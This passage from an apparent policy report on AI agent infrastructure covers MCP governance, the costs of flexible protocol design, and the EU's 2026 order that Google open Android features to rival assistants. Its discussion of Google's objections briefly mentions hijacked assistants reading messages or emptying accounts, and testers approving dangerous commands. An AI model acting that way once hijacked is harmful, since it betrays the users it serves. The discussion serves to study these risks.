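| MCP project | Anyone | Core Maintainers, unless a Lead Maintainer vetoes |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Members | A board with eight guaranteed Platinum seats |
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Rough consensus, as the groups' chairs and steering group judge it |
| W3C | Members; anyone in its community groups | Members review standards; community groups' reports are not standards |
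| NIST | Anyone can comment | NIST, for its own guidance |

The IETF already shapes part of MCP, because MCP borrows its authorisation rules from OAuth, an IETF standard. If the IETF changes how an agent proves its right to use a token, MCP will probably follow. Participating in the IETF is free in principle, but it takes years of meetings and email, and large companies can more easily pay someone to do it. WebMCP comes from a W3C community group, so it would need to go through a further, slower process to become a W3C standard.

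NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. So far it has mostly produced consultations and advice, including the identity paper that drew more than 600 responses. NIST joined the foundation as an Associate in the third quarter of 2026, with no more votes than Indira University, which joined in the same group. It can bring companies together, and government buyers may later ask for what it recommends, but it can't order MCP's maintainers to do anything.

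### Open code, open meetings and equal influence

Companies that back these protocols often call them open, which can mean several things. MCP's code and specification are open source, so anyone may copy and change them. Participation is also open because anyone can submit a proposal, but neither kind of openness gives everyone equal influence.

Suppose a consumer group wants every shop's server to identify the products that sellers have paid to promote. It could submit a proposal for free, but the proposal would fall outside the roadmap's five priority areas, so the maintainers would take longer to review it and ask for a stronger justification. Support from a working group would also help, but that working group might include engineers from the shops that sell those placements.

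It could copy MCP, add the field and publish the result in an afternoon, but no shop or agent would have to use the copy, and few would have a reason to. A more promising approach is to publish the field as an extension, which doesn't need anyone's permission. Shops would still have to fill in the field, and the developers of Claude, ChatGPT and other hosts would have to make their agents read it.

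When those developers do agree, they can get an extension adopted quickly. MCP Apps, which lets a tool show buttons and forms inside a conversation, grew out of work by OpenAI, Anthropic and an independent project. By February 2026, a month after its launch, ChatGPT, Claude and Visual Studio Code all supported it. The consumer group could follow the same procedure for its extension, but it has no chatbot with hundreds of millions of users in which to enable it.

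## How can these choices be kept open to revision?

The consumer group's field for paid placements would have been easy to add in November 2024, when MCP had hardly any users. But the group would have had little reason to ask for it, because researchers had not yet measured how strongly a product's position affects an agent's choice. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

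Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can detect quickly and correct easily. That usually takes extra resources at the start, so it isn't always worth doing.

### What is flexibility worth?

Suppose some shops and agent developers are about to adopt a payment format and can't tell whether it will need a field for the user's spending limit. A fixed format costs $1 million to build. A format that can take new fields later costs $1.2 million, because every program needs extra code and tests to handle fields it doesn't recognise. After a year they will know whether they need the field. Adding it then would cost $2 million with the fixed format, since everyone would have to replace their software, and $400,000 with the flexible one.

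| | Fixed format | Flexible format |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost if they don't need the field | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Total cost if they do | $3,000,000 | $1,600,000 |

If p is the probability that they need the field, the expected cost in millions is 1 + 2p for the fixed format and 1.2 + 0.4p for the flexible one. The two are equal when 1.6p = 0.2, or p = 12.5%. So the flexible format has the lower expected cost if the chance of needing the field is more than one in eight. Most agent protocols are new enough that their designers should probably assume the chance is higher than that.

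The threshold depends on how much the mistake would cost the companies. If going without the field would cost them $900,000 in disputed orders, they wouldn't spend $2 million to add it. The fixed format would then cost them at most $1.9 million, and the threshold would rise to 40%. If the losses fell on users instead, the companies would have no financial reason to pay for flexibility, however likely the losses were.

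### Technical ways to leave room for change

With version negotiation, two programs compare the protocol versions they support and use the newest one they share. Optional extensions add individual features, which programs that don't support them can ignore. Both methods let some users adopt changes early and still communicate with everyone else.

They also depend on software handling unknown values correctly, and a programmer can get this wrong for years without noticing. TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections, had version negotiation from the start. But when a browser offered a newer version than they supported, many servers dropped the connection instead of replying with the newest version they did support. TLS 1.3, released in 2018, therefore had to label its opening message as version 1.2 and put the real version number in an extension.

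Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, argue that the ability to change a protocol depends on using its mechanisms for change, and give examples where neglect made later changes harder or more expensive. Benjamin (2020), in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*, offers a way to exercise these mechanisms when there is nothing new to introduce. The technique reserves meaningless values that a browser can add at random to the list of features it offers. A correct server ignores them, but a faulty one fails to connect, so its owner finds the mistake before it spreads to other servers.

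An agent's developer could do the same by adding made-up extension names to some of its requests to shops. This would test only whether the shops' software ignores unrecognized extensions, and a real new field might still fail for other reasons. But skipping such tests can be expensive. If there were a 50% chance that old software would reject the spending-limit field, forcing the companies to spend the full $2 million, the flexible format would save money on average only if the chance of needing the field was above 25%.

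Expiry dates also keep change possible, because somebody has to act to keep the old arrangement. Since March 2026, new website certificates have lasted at most 200 days, and from March 2029 the limit will be 47 days. Most sites can't keep up with that by hand, so they automate renewal, which also makes it easier to replace an issuer that browsers stop trusting. But a missed renewal can take a working site offline. An expiry date on a protocol version would also need somebody with the power to enforce it, as the ARPANET's managers had.

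It also helps if people can replace an identity provider without losing the identity. Maria can change mail providers and keep her email address if it uses her café's own domain, but not if it ends in gmail.com. An agent's identifier could similarly belong to its principal, who could then move it and the agent's record to another registry. Registries may not offer this voluntarily, because customers who can't leave are valuable to them. American mobile carriers let customers take their numbers to a new carrier only after regulators required it in 2003.

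### Designing for disagreement

Some conflicts last because the parties want different things, and engineering can't make them agree. *Tussle in Cyberspace* (2002), a paper by David Clark and three other internet engineers, calls these conflicts tussles. It advises designers to write protocols that let the outcome differ from place to place and change over time. If a protocol makes one side win, the losers will work around it and may damage the design in doing so.

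Clark's group also recommends separating the functions people fight over from the ones they don't. Domain names combine both. A name such as pumps.com helps a browser find a machine, but it can also be a trademark, so companies' disputes over brands became disputes over the internet's naming system.

The user-agent string in Amazon's case against Perplexity has a similar problem, because it would help Amazon both report a faulty agent and block it. A registry's pseudonymous identifier would partly separate reporting from blocking. Amazon could still block all agents, but it would find it harder to single out a competitor's.

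Leaving choices open makes a system harder to build and test. Ten optional extensions, each on or off, give 1,024 combinations, and nobody will test them all. Clark's group acknowledged that choice can burden ordinary users, and expected other companies to rate the options or package them.

Supporting old options also gives attackers a way in. Browsers worked around the faulty TLS servers by retrying failed connections with an older version. In 2014 Google researchers showed that an attacker on the network could make connections fail until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, a version from 1996, and then steal login cookies through its weak encryption. WireGuard, a protocol for private networks, avoids this risk by offering only one set of encryption methods. If somebody breaks one of those methods, all users have to update. That is reasonable inside a company, which can update both ends of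 a connection, but it is much harder across thousands of independently run shops and agents.

### Europe orders Google to open Android

A platform's owner may refuse access that the platform's design could easily allow. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law from 2022, lets regulators overrule some refusals by the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies' services free access to the same operating system features that its own services use. In January 2026 the European Commission began to specify what this means for AI assistants on Google's Android operating system, which about 60% of mobile users in Europe have.

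People can install ChatGPT or Claude on an Android phone, but Google's assistant, Gemini, can do more there. Holding down the home button opens Google's tools and gives them access to what is on the screen, and Gemini can operate other apps in the background. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) reports that only the default assistant can search the data that apps store centrally on the phone, and that only one assistant can be the default at a time. The default setting therefore limits every other assistant, even for someone who prefers to use several.

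The Commission's final decision, on July 16, 2026, covers eleven features. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must let rival assistants respond to their own wake words, read data that apps and the user have agreed to share, carry out tasks in other apps, and run in the background. Google can't make access depend on being the default assistant or add unnecessary steps. If it gives Gemini a new function within one of these features, it must give rivals the same function at the same time.

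Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares the decision with the draft the Commission published in April.

| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 13 | 12 (11 by the Commission's count) |
| Certification of rival assistants | None | Google may require it for five features |
| Main deadline | Early 2027 | August 2027; August 2028 for several wake words at once |
| Google's duties | Often to open a particular programming interface | More often to achieve a result |
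| Google's progress reports | Published | Mostly published only if the Commission asks |

The five features that may need certification include reading apps' data and acting inside other apps, the two that matter most to an assistant competing with Gemini. *Keeping the Gate* criticises the Commission for giving Google control over certification, because the Commission had told Apple in an earlier case that a gatekeeper couldn't decide which companies benefit. Google must publish the certification terms by May 2027 and then decide each application within four weeks.

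The Commission's change from naming interfaces to asking for results lets Google redesign an interface that it might otherwise have to keep after something better comes along. Outside developers can test whether a named interface works, but it is harder to check whether rivals get equal access. Asking for results seems right for a technology that changes this quickly. The choice would be more convincing if the Commission had kept the public reports that would help outsiders check those results.

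### Google's objections

In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) present the Google Android security team's objections to the decision. They say that assistants such as ChatGPT already run safely on Android as ordinary apps, and that phone makers vet those with deeper access. Under the decision, Google can't require certification before an app gets continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen. They add that users must be able to bypass certification even for the features it covers, so a scammer could persuade someone to give a malicious app control of their phone.

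The Commission relies on user consent here, under the same conditions that apply to Google. This makes competition fairer but doesn't necessarily make users safe. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which is a reason to doubt that people will catch a bad request from an assistant. Google's case on safety is good, even though Google also gains if Gemini keeps its advantages.

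Its complaint about certifiers is weaker. Kleidermacher and Liderman say that outside certifiers could approve apps without oversight by Google. But Wolters Kluwer reports that Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certificate, and can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm. Google doesn't have the final say on each approval, but a company with a rival product is not an obvious choice for that job.

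Apple (2026), which has a similar interest, suggested a different design in its response to the April draft. A rival assistant would send its requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would carry out the permitted ones. This could stop a hijacked assistant from reading a user's messages or emptying an account. The design would also let Apple or Google see every request and decide which ones to refuse.

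Google has appealed to the EU General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. An appeal doesn't suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it, so Google still has to prepare for the 2027 deadline. The decision carries no fines, and the Commission would need a separate investigation to penalise Google for ignoring it. Nobody can yet say whether the decision will give users better assistants or expose them to more fraud. It binds only Google, so Amazon may still refuse to serve an assistant that can open the Amazon app on somebody's phone.

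### Should governments wait?

Chan expects companies to build most agent infrastructure without government help. The one clear task for governments is to let others verify official IDs, since only governments can confirm that those are genuine. Before governments intervene in other infrastructure, Chan recommends monitoring its security, neutrality (whether it works equally well for all agents) and interoperability. If monitoring reveals a failure, governments can bring companies together to write a standard, regulate them, or set up an institution to do the job. Chan warns that governments may lack the skill to build infrastructure themselves and that people may avoid using it for fear of surveillance.

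Scott Morton thinks waiting would be a mistake in the case of mobile phones. American and European authorities spent more than a decade trying to deal with Google's monopoly in search, largely without success, and preventing a monopoly in AI services should cost much less than breaking one up. Chan's own examples from finance also support acting early. US regulators standardised circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too fast, only after the 1987 stock market crash, and the US created a council to monitor risks across the financial system only after the 2008 crisis.

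Opponents of early rules reply that regulators may lock in a design before anyone understands it. Apple complains that the Commission drafted its Android measures in under three months, and that such short proceedings don't suit a technology that changes so quickly. More neutral observers also think the field is immature. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, report that some practices for managing agents' risks are well established, but that those for systems of many agents are still being researched. Hadfield and colleagues point out that an agent can split into versions, copy itself exactly or merge with another agent. Such changes would soon make it hard to apply a law that gave each agent one permanent number.

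This is a good argument against requiring a particular ID format today. It is weaker against requiring equal access to Android, because Google has already chosen a design that favors Gemini. If the Commission had waited, that design would have stayed in place and more people would have got used to it.

Chaffer is more concerned with who takes part than with when governments act. Early technical choices may entrench one way of governing agents, often without much public debate, so Chaffer wants the people those choices affect to help write the standards. These would include "Know Your Agent" rules, modelled on banks' identity checks. The rules would require establishing which agent is acting, for whom and within what limits, and keeping a record of what it did.

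Wider participation might have included a consumer group when MCP's maintainers chose their priorities. But it takes time, and a group that can speak but not vote may change very little. Participation also doesn't guarantee a good standard. If all the participants agreed to link each agent to a named person, people who need anonymity could still lose it, and the mistake might be especially hard to correct because many organisations had negotiated the standard.

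### From monitoring to a rule

Chan leaves open what evidence would justify stronger intervention. A regulator could start by measuring how much harm a restriction does. It might give Gemini and a rival assistant the same 100 tasks on the same phone. If Gemini completes 90 and the rival 60, the restriction may be holding the rival back, or the rival may be worse. The regulator could then retest the rival on a phone that gives it Gemini's access. If it now completes 85, the restriction explains 25 tasks of the 30-task gap.

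A gap like that would justify a rule if the company responsible had little reason to close it and users couldn't easily switch to another product. Both seem true of Android, since Google competes with the assistants it restricts, and few people will buy another phone to get a better assistant. The case for a rule is weaker when an agent's undo button is badly placed, because the developer loses customers if a competitor's button is easier to find. The regulator might still intervene if people discovered the problem only after losing money.

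Somebody should also have tried a remedy before a regulator requires it. A few shops and one agent developer could spend a month testing a field that marks paid placements, and the regulator could then see whether agents' recommendations changed. An identity system for agents that copy themselves would need a much longer trial. If adoption is too fast to wait for the trial to end, the regulator may have to act on weaker evidence, and should then choose a rule that is easy to withdraw.

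A duty to keep records or allow outside tests is fairly easy to withdraw, because nobody has to rebuild an interface when it is repealed. It also produces evidence for deciding whether a stronger rule is necessary. For anything harder to reverse, a regulator can set a review date or say in advance what would change its mind. The European Commission did some of this in a second decision in July, which requires Google to share search data with rivals. The Commission said in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) that it might amend that decision as the market develops, particularly its rules for anonymizing the data, and that it could draw on independent evaluations.
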